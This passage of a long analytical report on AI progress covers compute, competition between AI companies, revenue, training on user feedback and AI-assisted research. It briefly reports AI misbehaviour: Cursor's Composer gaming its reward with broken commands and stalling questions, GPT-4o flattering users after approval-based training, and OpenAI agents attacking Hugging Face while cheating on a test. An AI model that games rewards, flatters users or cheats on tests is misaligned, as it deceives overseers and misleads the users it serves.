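Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon, because the slowdown affects both training and the search for methods. For example, suppose compute has been quadrupling every year, which is two doublings, while the horizon has doubled every seven months. If compute then doubles only once a year, the horizon takes 14 months to double.

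The result requires γ to stay constant as models grow. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose members share training methods but differ in size. Over about four orders of magnitude of compute, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation in the horizons, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model used its compute. The horizons of the largest models levelled off somewhat, and most of the horizons were estimates from other benchmarks, so the researchers called the evidence consistent with the theory but not decisive.

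They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under this forecast, an AI system with a 50% chance of completing a one-month task arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. More distant milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown.

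These dates now look too late. The model predicts that steady growth in compute produces steady growth in the horizon. OpenAI's compute kept growing about fourfold a year after 2024, yet the frontier horizon began doubling much faster. So either γ or λ/β changed, or something the model leaves out was adding to progress. Reinforcement learning is an obvious candidate for what changed in 2024, and if its contribution fades, the old relationship between compute and progress could return.

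The model also leaves out researchers. Whitfill and colleagues sketched a version in which progress in methods depends on both experimental compute and labour. The forecast hardly changes if hiring slows along with chip purchases, but some of the lost progress comes back if labour keeps growing because AI does more of the work. How much comes back depends on whether research is mainly short of labour or of compute for experiments. In a July 2026 note, METR listed a shortage of experimental compute among the things that could stop an acceleration, but didn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

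## Competition between companies and what it rewards

AI companies buy chips and hire researchers partly because they expect to take customers from one another. The Tullock contest, a simple economic model of competition, shows how much of any speedup in AI progress this motive could explain.

### A contest for a prize

Suppose n equal firms compete for a prize worth V. Each firm chooses how much to spend, and its chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If it spends x and all the firms together spend X, its expected profit is

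V × x/X − x

The firm raises its spending until one more dollar adds exactly one dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when V(X − x)/X² = 1. Because the firms are equal, X is n times x, and therefore

spending per firm = (n − 1)V/n²

total spending = (n − 1)V/n

Two firms competing for a $100 billion prize spend $25 billion each, or $50 billion together. Four firms spend only $18.75 billion each, because each has a smaller chance of winning, but together they spend $75 billion. Firms also spend more when they are evenly matched. If one of two firms gets three times as much research per dollar as the other, each spends only $18.75 billion, because the weaker firm has little hope of winning and the stronger one doesn't need to try as hard.

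The AI industry doesn't fit several of the contest's assumptions. It has no single winner, though this matters little if a firm's chance of winning is taken to mean its market share. Firms learn from their rivals' releases, which reduces the reward for being first. They also spend investors' money and would not bear all the harm from a serious accident, so they may spend more than the formula predicts. The most important difference here is that AI research can increase the prize, V, which the contest treats as fixed, because better models can do more of the work that people pay for.

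If V doubles once, spending doubles and then stays at the new level. If a given amount of research produced the same gain every year, progress would speed up once and then hold steady, like curve B earlier. It would keep getting faster only if the expected prize kept growing or if better models made research more productive. But a given amount of research may produce smaller gains each year, since the leading companies roughly quadrupled their compute every year before 2024 without any lasting rise in the pace of progress. The prize may therefore have to keep growing just to keep progress steady.

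The expected prize has grown. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was boasting of a $30 trillion potential market as it prepared to sell shares. If that figure is yearly revenue, it is about a quarter of the world's current output, so the expected prize can't double many more times unless AI makes the whole economy much larger.

Competition is also a poor guide to the timing of progress, because it predicts how much firms will spend but not when one of them will find a method that works. ChatGPT's success in late 2022 made the potential rewards look much bigger and set off the surge in chip sales, yet the best models barely improved in the year after GPT-4. Some of that spending probably paid for experiments that led to reasoning models.

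### What companies compete on

Competition rewards companies for releasing models early. Anthropic took more than a year to follow Claude 3 Opus with Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, although it released smaller models in between. Opus 4.5 came out that November, Opus 4.6 less than three months later, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview two months after that. A company can move this quickly because it can apply more reinforcement learning to a model it has already pretrained. It has a reason to do so because customers can switch as soon as a rival offers something better.

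Competition affects what companies work on as well as when they release it. OpenAI, for example, chose a smaller training run for GPT-5 partly because it lacked time. Coding also suits a company in a hurry, because customers pay for it and a computer can check the results. Research that takes years to produce results is less attractive. If gw is right that OpenAI left problems in its pretraining unfixed until 2026, haste may have been one reason, though nothing published confirms it.

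Companies also bid for staff. Karpf reports that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and that its competitors offer top engineers eight- or nine-figure pay. The supply of experienced researchers is limited in the short run, and much of this money moves them between companies without adding to their number. Pay can therefore rise much faster than the amount of research. The moves may still speed up the industry by spreading knowledge of what works.

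Responsible practices can also attract recruits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking new employees who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then almost always became more interested in the practice, an effect Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the effect but worries that candidates may name a practice just to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about what matters to recruits.

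### Faster releases and faster progress

More frequent releases can make progress look faster when it isn't. Suppose a company's internal models improve by a steady 15 points a year. If it releases its best model once a year, the public version is on average six months, or 7.5 points, behind. If it switches to a release every three months, the average gap falls to about 1.9 points. The new schedule alone therefore gives the public a gain of 5.6 points. After that, the public models improve at 15 points a year, as before, in steps of 3.75 points.

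The new schedule thus produces a jump but no lasting acceleration, though the two are easy to confuse if one looks only at the months around the switch. The schedule change doesn't explain the speed-up of 2024. Epoch AI still found a steeper slope after adjusting its data for more frequent releases, and the faster trend has lasted much longer than a schedule change could account for. A single company's progress is easier to judge when its models are dated by when staff could first use them, as METR did with Anthropic's unreleased models.

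Public releases can also understate progress. If a company holds back its best model for safety or commercial reasons, public progress appears to slow while the company's research continues. Release dates therefore reflect companies' decisions about what to sell more closely than the pace of their research.

### Reasons to exaggerate, deny and conceal

Much of the evidence about acceleration comes from companies that benefit from particular answers. For example, a company that wants to raise money has a reason to say that progress is speeding up. In June 2026, Anthropic's Jack Clark said the company saw signs that progress would speed up in the coming years, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*. Anthropic was preparing for its share sale by late summer.

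*Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) argues that even alarm about AI advertises Anthropic, and that slowing the frontier would protect the companies already there. The first claim has some force, because a product that might transform or endanger the world sounds valuable. But AI stocks fell in the week after the industry's leaders called for a slowdown, so the warnings had a financial cost. The fall also suggests that investors were paying for rapid progress, which would tempt a company to exaggerate how fast it was moving. METR's access to internal data makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented its acceleration, though it doesn't establish how large the acceleration was.

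Safety policies create the opposite temptation. A company that has promised stricter precautions once AI doubles its pace has a reason to estimate the speed-up at just below two times, as Anthropic did in August 2026. The next month, its chief executive wrote in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. Both statements can be true, since a speed-up of 1.9 times is drastic, but they leave very different impressions. Each suits the document it appeared in, the first a report on whether the company had crossed a threshold and the second a call for new rules.

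Competition also gives companies a reason for secrecy. Disclosing a company's unreleased models would show competitors what is possible, and disclosing its methods would show them how to achieve it. Anthropic gave this reason for redacting METR's assessment. Brinsa points out that a model may already be helping to build its successor while outsiders still know only the previous generation. Secrecy might also intensify the race. Firms in the simple contest can work out what their rivals will spend, but a company that can't see how far ahead a rival is may assume the worst and spend more.

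Outside evaluators working inside the companies could reduce these problems. Amodei proposed this in September, citing the supervisors who work inside banks, and Anthropic immediately committed to it. Karpf replies that bank supervision works only because governments require it and can impose large fines. Karpf also argues that an evaluator who does similar work for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for a job at the company. METR has already had a similar problem: one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic before declining. Public funding and a legal right of access would help more than a company's goodwill, because the company could not withdraw them.

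### Why no firm wants to slow down alone

The contest can also show why companies keep racing even when they would prefer a slower race. Suppose each of the two firms competing for $100 billion can spend either its usual $25 billion or half of that. The table gives one firm's expected profit in billions of dollars.

| | Rival spends 12.5 | Rival spends 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm spends 12.5 | 37.5 | 20.8 |
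| Firm spends 25 | 41.7 | 25.0 |

Each firm earns more by spending $25 billion, whatever its rival does, so both spend it and make $25 billion each. They would make $37.5 billion each if both held back. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* describes the AI companies' position the same way. Joe Benton, who left an Anthropic safety team in September, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are "trapped in a race" and that if they stop, less conscientious people will take their place, according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026).

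Amodei's September essay proposed a way for companies to slow down despite competition. It gave two reasons for doing so: progress had become faster, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked the software platform Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to make models safer. Besides evaluators, the plan called for companies in democratic countries to agree on standards and limits, and for governments to seek an understanding with China.

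The leaders of OpenAI, Google's AI division and xAI quickly expressed support. OpenAI's Sam Altman also said that safety concerns would delay his company's share sale. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 AI workers petitioned the US government. Karpf was more critical, saying that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

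An agreement between competitors may break antitrust law, so the plan included possible waivers from the US government. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. The two firms in the table make 50% more profit by agreeing to spend less, even if their restraint makes nobody safer, which is a reason for suspicion. A slowdown could still be a good idea, but the extra profit is a good reason for governments, not the companies, to set its terms.

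The US government has so far asked for much less. On 29 September the White House and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026) describes as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Internal controls and audits could make the race safer and easier to observe, but the dilemma remains because they don't limit how fast a company may develop AI.

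### What Anthropic's delay changed

Anthropic slowed down slightly on its own. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company announced this less than two weeks after its stock market debut. It had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). It also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

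Delaying a training run by six weeks could lose a company its lead but barely slow the industry's progress. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that such a delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though this is probably slightly too low. The main reason is that research continues during the delay. A single delay is the reverse of curve A, because it lowers the level once without changing the slope.

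A waiting period can lower the rate of progress, because it applies to every new model. Its effect also grows as progress speeds up. With a 14-day wait, researchers lack the newest model about 23% of the time if a better one arrives every 60 days, and 70% of the time if one arrives every 20 days. Lifland estimates that keeping the 14-day rule throughout would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for legislation would delay it by about two months. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic's offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

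Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. A cap on every company would directly limit spending in the contest, so no firm would fall behind by complying. Mowshowitz objects to a different part of Anthropic's strategy. Amodei admits that the Race to the Top works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race for more powerful AI as well as better safety, when it could do much of the safety work from second place.

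The deeper disagreement is about China. Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A slowdown in the United States alone could therefore use up the whole lead and still gain less than the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. It might gain more if Chinese companies depend on copying American advances, since they would then slow down too. Lifland thinks many years are needed, and so wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume research, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

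## What companies earn and learn from products in use

A company that delays releasing a model also gives up what it would gain from people using it. Use brings in revenue, which pays for more compute. It leaves a record of what people accepted, corrected or rejected, which the company can train on. It also shows researchers where the model fails, so they know what to work on next.

*A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) describes a flywheel in which compute improves models, better models attract customers, and customers' payments buy more compute. Friar is OpenAI's chief financial officer and was making the case for its business, but such a loop could raise the rate of progress if it is strong enough. The same is true of what companies learn from products in use.

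### Revenue since 2024

AI companies usually quote annualised revenue, which is the revenue of a recent period scaled up to a full year. OpenAI doesn't disclose how it calculates this. In the table, the figures for the third quarter of 2026 are that quarter's revenue times four.

| Annualised revenue | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2023 | $2 billion | $0.09 billion |
| End of 2024 | $6 billion | $1 billion |
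| End of 2025 | Over $20 billion | $9 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $40 billion | $68 billion |
| End of November 2026 | About $50 billion | Not published |

OpenAI's figures up to 2025 come from Friar, and Anthropic's come from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. OpenAI had already reached about $50 billion by the end of September, so it hardly grew in the next two months. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reports that this was about 20% below the company's target, partly because customers were unenthusiastic about its newest model.

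The two columns aren't quite comparable. Anthropic counts the full value of sales that cloud companies make on its behalf, and these make up nearly half its revenue. OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that a $70 billion figure for OpenAI had included partners' sales in full. The two companies' revenues may have been about equal in September if counted the same way.

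In the spring, Todd treated revenue as the hardest benchmark to game, since customers pay only for what is useful to them. The combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. Todd wondered whether Anthropic, once it had caught up with OpenAI, would slow to OpenAI's rate or keep growing tenfold a year, which would speed up the whole industry's growth.

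Revenue growth seems to have slowed in the third quarter. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion to $17 billion. That is a 47% increase, down from 144% in the quarter before. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue rose almost 50%, from $6.7 billion to $10 billion. The two companies' combined revenue grew at an annual rate of about 4.7-fold, the same as in 2025, but OpenAI's growth then stalled.

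One quarter is little evidence, and price cuts hid some of the growth in use. The cuts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the two quarters; without them, its revenue would have grown by about 52%. Still, revenue growth was falling in the same months when METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before. Revenue helps show whether people want a product, but it depends too much on prices, competitors and the reception of individual models to show how fast AI is improving.

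### Customers' money and investors' money

OpenAI's revenue covers about half of its costs. In the third quarter it had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, so revenue covered 48% of its $20.9 billion in adjusted costs. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, gives a larger operating loss of $13.5 billion, which would lower the share to 43%. On the adjusted figures, the share rose from 40% in the second quarter to 48% in the third, and the additional revenue paid for about 80% of the additional costs.

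Investors cover the spending that revenue does not. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, and a person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet. At that rate, the money would last almost three years. Raising more has become harder, however, and OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round even after lowering its target.

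Anthropic's revenue nearly covers its costs. In the third quarter, it had an operating loss of $567 million on costs of $17.5 billion, including $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 the company's operations, for the first time, brought in more cash than they used. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the company had raised $141 billion from investors by October and still had $131 billion of it. It then raised most of another $81 billion by selling shares to the public.

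Anthropic no longer needs outside capital to pay its current bills, but it has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so it can meet these commitments only if revenue grows several times over or investors make up the difference. Anthropic also rents most of its chips. Its customers' payments cover the rent, while cloud companies fund the data centres, so a good part of the outside capital behind Anthropic's growth is on other companies' books.

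### Training on what users accept

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how the coding company Cursor trained its Tab model on users' behaviour. The model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. It handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor used programmers' responses to the suggestions for reinforcement learning.

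Suppose the company wants the model to show a suggestion only if there is at least a 25% chance that the user will accept it. It can give the model 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

If a suggestion has a 40% chance of acceptance, the model gains 0.15 points on average by showing it. At 10%, it loses 0.15 points on average, so showing nothing is better. Developers don't have to supply these probabilities to the model. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's length.

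The method needs users' responses to the current version of the model, since responses to an old version show only how good that version's choices were. Cursor therefore releases an updated model, collects responses to it, trains on them and releases again. One round of release and collection took 1.5 to 2 hours, whereas most AI companies wait months between releases.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and the share that users accepted was 28% higher in relative terms. If the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would make 79 and users would still accept about 30, while rejected suggestions would fall from 70 to 49. So the new model interrupted people less often, which helps anyone who writes code all day, but it supplied hardly any more code that they wanted.

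Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. Cursor says it is much easier to simulate the computer such an agent works on than the person directing it, and live use removes the need to simulate that person. Cursor produced a new version every five hours. According to a summary by daily.dev, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.3% more often, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.1% and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Composer also learned to cheat, sometimes by issuing broken commands to avoid a penalty for bad work, or by asking needless questions to put off an edit that might fail.

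Companies can't train on everything their customers type. As of 2025, OpenAI's terms let it train on a consumer's ChatGPT conversations unless the consumer opted out, but not on data from businesses and developers unless they agreed to share it. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking consumers whether it could train on their chats, and it also excluded commercial customers. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from metered use. Anthropic's terms therefore probably exclude much of the usage that earns it the most from training.

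### When users reward the wrong thing

OpenAI learned in 2025 how users' approval can make a model worse. On 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged rash decisions.

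The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that this weakened the main reward signal. As a hypothetical example, suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, and a flattering one scores 0.4 and 0.9. If approval makes up 10% of the reward and quality the rest, the honest answer wins by 0.77 to 0.45. If approval makes up 60%, the flattering one wins by 0.70 to 0.62, and training will produce more flattery even though no one asked for it.

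More data of the same kind wouldn't have helped. Some of OpenAI's testers felt the model was slightly off, but ordinary users preferred it to the old version in trials. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that these results persuaded the company to go ahead. The trials repeated the error because they measured the same momentary approval as the buttons. The buttons were probably not the only cause. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's early view that several changes, each of which had looked good on its own, may have caused the problem together.

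A rejected line of code is a better signal than a thumbs-down because the programmer has a separate reason to care whether the code works. Even so, Composer learned to earn reward in unintended ways. The risk grows with the gap between what users can judge immediately and what proves useful later, and for advice or research that gap can be very large.

### Learning what to fix

The withdrawal of the update also shows the value of feedback that never enters training directly. OpenAI's staff read users' written complaints and corrected an error that the button presses had helped to cause. The company also announced in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

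More routinely, a company notices that customers keep failing at a certain type of task. Its engineers reproduce the failure, write similar exercises with automatic checks, and train the next model on them. They need only enough reports to recognise the problem, not millions of recorded choices, and they can write the exercises without using customer data. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) says that customers' difficulties help shape its research in this way, but gives no example of a research decision that changed as a result.

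Companies can fix some problems without a new model. In the same article, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the software around it kept more of its earlier reasoning and managed its working text better. The model also produced only a sixth as much output. A company can make this particular improvement only once. There is no evidence that customers' complaints prompted the change, but problems of this type, such as an agent forgetting what it has already tried, are easy to notice in use.

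Customer use can also steer research towards a new kind of work. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reached $1 billion in annualised revenue within six months of its launch in 2025, which gave the company a strong reason to keep improving its models at long programming tasks. The same skills are useful for AI research, so customers were paying Anthropic to improve a tool that its own researchers use.

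### What open models reveal about user data

If data from users were essential to making a leading model, companies with few users should be far behind. Open-weight models are a way to test this, because anybody can download one and run it on their own machines, and the developer then gets neither payment nor a record of what users accepted.

According to Epoch AI, the best open models have been an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, behind the best closed ones since January 2026. (Outsiders can use a closed model but not download it.) Several of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, including Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. OpenAI has more than a billion weekly users and 2.5 million business customers, according to *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026). Moonshot almost certainly has only a small fraction as many. Having that many more users has produced a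 lead of at most a few months.

The gap between open and closed models hasn't widened as the closed companies' products have grown, either. *How far behind is open-source AI?* compares each record-setting open model with the first closed model to reach the same score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The lag was almost ten months for DeepSeek's V3 in December 2024 and has since narrowed to between 2 and 3.5 months. Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, wrote in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* that he was surprised the closed companies hadn't pulled further ahead, given how much more compute they have.

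A good objection to this test is that benchmarks may miss improvements that come from use. Cursor's training made a model less annoying without making it supply much more useful code, and a benchmark would hardly register that change. Lambert thinks closed models tend to be sturdier and more generally useful than open ones with similar scores. *How far behind are open models?* found open models 4 to 6 months behind on nine public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on eight private ones, whose questions developers can't see. The gap on public benchmarks therefore seems to be smaller partly because open developers prepare for them. Still, even a ten-month gap is small given such a large difference in users.

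Followers can also learn from the leaders' products through distillation, which means sending a rival's model many questions and training their own model on the answers. If the rival improved those answers with data from its users, the follower gets some of the benefit without having the users. User data could therefore be important at the frontier even if the gap between leaders and followers is small, because one company's data would be helping several. Distillation can't easily explain how a company would take the lead, but the developers of open models haven't done that. Published research and engineers' growing experience with reinforcement learning would also narrow the gap, and the available comparisons don't separate these causes.

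Comparing the leading companies with each other avoids some of this difficulty. OpenAI has had far more users than Anthropic throughout, yet an Anthropic model led the ECI in June 2026, so the number of users can't determine who leads. The kind of user might still matter, because many of Anthropic's customers are programmers, whose work gives clearer feedback than conversation does.

Cursor is perhaps the most telling case because it has so much of this data. Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* describes how Cursor took an open-source model and trained it further for the way its customers work. For Composer 2.5, the base was one of the Kimi models. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 came close behind the top entries in an independent ranking of coding agents. It cost $0.44 a task, compared with $4.14 for one version of Claude. Data from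 use evidently helps to turn a good general model into a cheap and competitive product. But the general model came from a company with few users, and Cursor also relied on artificial exercises, so the result doesn't show how much the live data contributed.

### From better products to faster progress

Revenue could change the growth rate. Suppose every dollar a company spends on compute brings in r dollars of revenue, and the company spends a share s of that revenue on compute in the next round. Its compute budget then grows by a factor of r × s per round. If r is 1.5 and s is 80%, the budget grows by 20% per round, however large the company becomes. This is ordinary exponential growth. The growth rate increases only if r or s rises or the rounds get shorter, and it keeps increasing only if those changes continue.

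At Anthropic, r rose and then fell. Sacra calculates that revenue was 2.08 times compute and infrastructure costs in the second quarter of 2026 and 1.72 times in the third, when the company had to rent expensive chips at short notice. The same accounts imply a ratio of about 1.4 in the first quarter. These costs cover research as well as serving customers, so the ratio is only a rough guide to what a further dollar would earn. The drop still illustrates a limit on the loop, because when chips are scarce, part of any extra revenue pays for higher prices on the same chips.

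OpenAI's history also gives little sign that revenue has made compute grow faster. Friar reports that the company's compute and revenue both roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, and takes this as evidence that more compute would have brought in more customers. Three yearly figures can't show which caused which, and investors were paying for much of the compute throughout. Revenue has probably done more to sustain that growth than to speed it up. This still matters because no group of investors could pay for compute to triple every year for long. If OpenAI's sales stay flat, it will have to find more outside capital or let its compute grow more slowly.

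Training on users' choices mostly gives each product a one-time gain. Once Tab has learned when not to make a suggestion, it can learn little more about that from another billion key presses. Companies can repeat the training on each new model, but if every model gains about the same amount, performance is higher but doesn't improve any faster. Knowing what to fix usually has a similar effect, except when it leads a company into work like coding, where better models also help build the next ones.

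People who use a model for open-ended work judge results that no program can check. If companies could train on those judgements reliably, they could extend reinforcement learning to kinds of work it has barely reached. But longer tasks produce fewer judgements. A programmer accepts or rejects a line of code within seconds, while someone using an agent that takes a week to finish a task judges its work once a week, often before knowing whether the work was any good.

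## How much AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic's researchers use Claude to help build the next Claude. More code should lead to more finished work and more research, then to better methods and models, but some of the gain is lost at each step. In spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code as in 2024. That autumn, METR judged that the company was improving its models only about twice as fast as before.

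### More code and more finished work

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May. Before Anthropic released its coding agent in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The amount of code merged per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, but by the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer was merging eight times as much per day as in 2024.

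The 80% doesn't measure a speed-up, because engineers could hand most of their typing to Claude and still finish no more than before. The eightfold increase in lines of code is better evidence, though Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. One reason is that AI tends to write longer code. In METR's early 2025 trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI (95% interval 1.2 to 2.6). If the same were true at Anthropic, eight times as many lines would represent only about 4.4 times as much work.

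Some of the new code also does things that nobody badly needed. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic is unlikely to have paid someone to do that, so the fixes were probably worth less to it than four years of an engineer's work would have cost.

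Claude has quickly become better at producing working code. On the most open-ended tasks, the share of sessions in which it succeeded without needing correction rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May. However, another copy of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, and the mix of tasks changes over time. In one case, an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the setting responsible in about two hours. Finding it would normally have taken two or three days.

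Many at Anthropic thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. But people still have to review the code, and they can't read eight times as fast. Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck. The company now also has Claude check every change, and estimates that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website.

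### Kwa's argument from eight times the code

In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa estimated how much more research this extra code represents and concluded that coding agents alone had plausibly more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. The factor by which AI multiplies researchers' effective work is called labour uplift.

Kwa divides research into coding and everything else, such as thinking, writing and discussing results, and starts from a standard economic formula:

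research output = code^a × other work^(1 − a)

Here a is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at a half, roughly the median answer from the people Kwa asked. If code increases eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or 2.8. The result depends a good deal on a. If researchers spent only a third of their time coding before AI, output would only double.

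The formula also assumes that researchers can replace other work with code to a moderate degree, for example by running an experiment instead of thinking about what it would show. Kwa tested other assumptions using the elasticity of substitution. This is the percentage by which the ratio of code to other work rises when code becomes 1% cheaper relative to other work. For each elasticity, one can calculate how much faster coding must have become to produce eight times the code:

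| Elasticity | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 |

The uplift is nearly the same at an elasticity of 0.5 as at 2, which is the most attractive feature of Kwa's argument. At 0.5, coding becomes enormously faster, but researchers soon have all the code they can use and spend the saved time on other work. At 2, coding is only about five times as fast, but researchers do little else.

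This argument works only if researchers write code because it is worth their time. Suppose instead that every unit of code needs a fixed amount of thought. A researcher who used to spend half the day coding could at most double their output of both code and thought, even if coding took no time, so most of an eightfold increase in code would be waste. Kwa takes the eightfold increase as evidence that code and thought aren't tied together so strictly, but a sceptic can take it as evidence that people are producing code they don't need. They might do this because coding with AI is more fun than other work, or because colleagues notice how much code they produce. Some of the code also goes into products such as Claude Code, which bring in money but don't directly improve the next model.

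Adjusting for longer code alone lowers the uplift from 2.8 to about 2.1. If half of the remaining code is also nearly useless, the uplift falls to 1.5. One of Kwa's colleagues at METR thought the real increase in code might be closer to 2.5-fold, which would make the uplift 1.6.

Kwa's best reply is that longer code can't explain much of the growth after late 2025, because the newer models weren't noticeably wordier. Code per person was already 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI was writing most of it. It rose to 5.8 times the old level in the next quarter and to eight times in the quarter after that. Kwa's central estimate was an uplift of about 2.5, but others at METR disagreed. The argument makes an uplift between 1.5 and 3 plausible for the spring of 2026, but it doesn't show that the uplift was above two.

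### Carrying out experiments and choosing them

Kwa's calculation assumes AI helps only with coding, which is probably too pessimistic. AI already helps a great deal with running experiments, though less with choosing them.

Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The results show how good Claude has become at trying things out when a computer can measure the result. They don't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast, because the size of the gain depends on how slow the starting code is.

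In a more open-ended project, researchers tested whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They measured how much of the gap they could close between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed 23% of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed their own experiments, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

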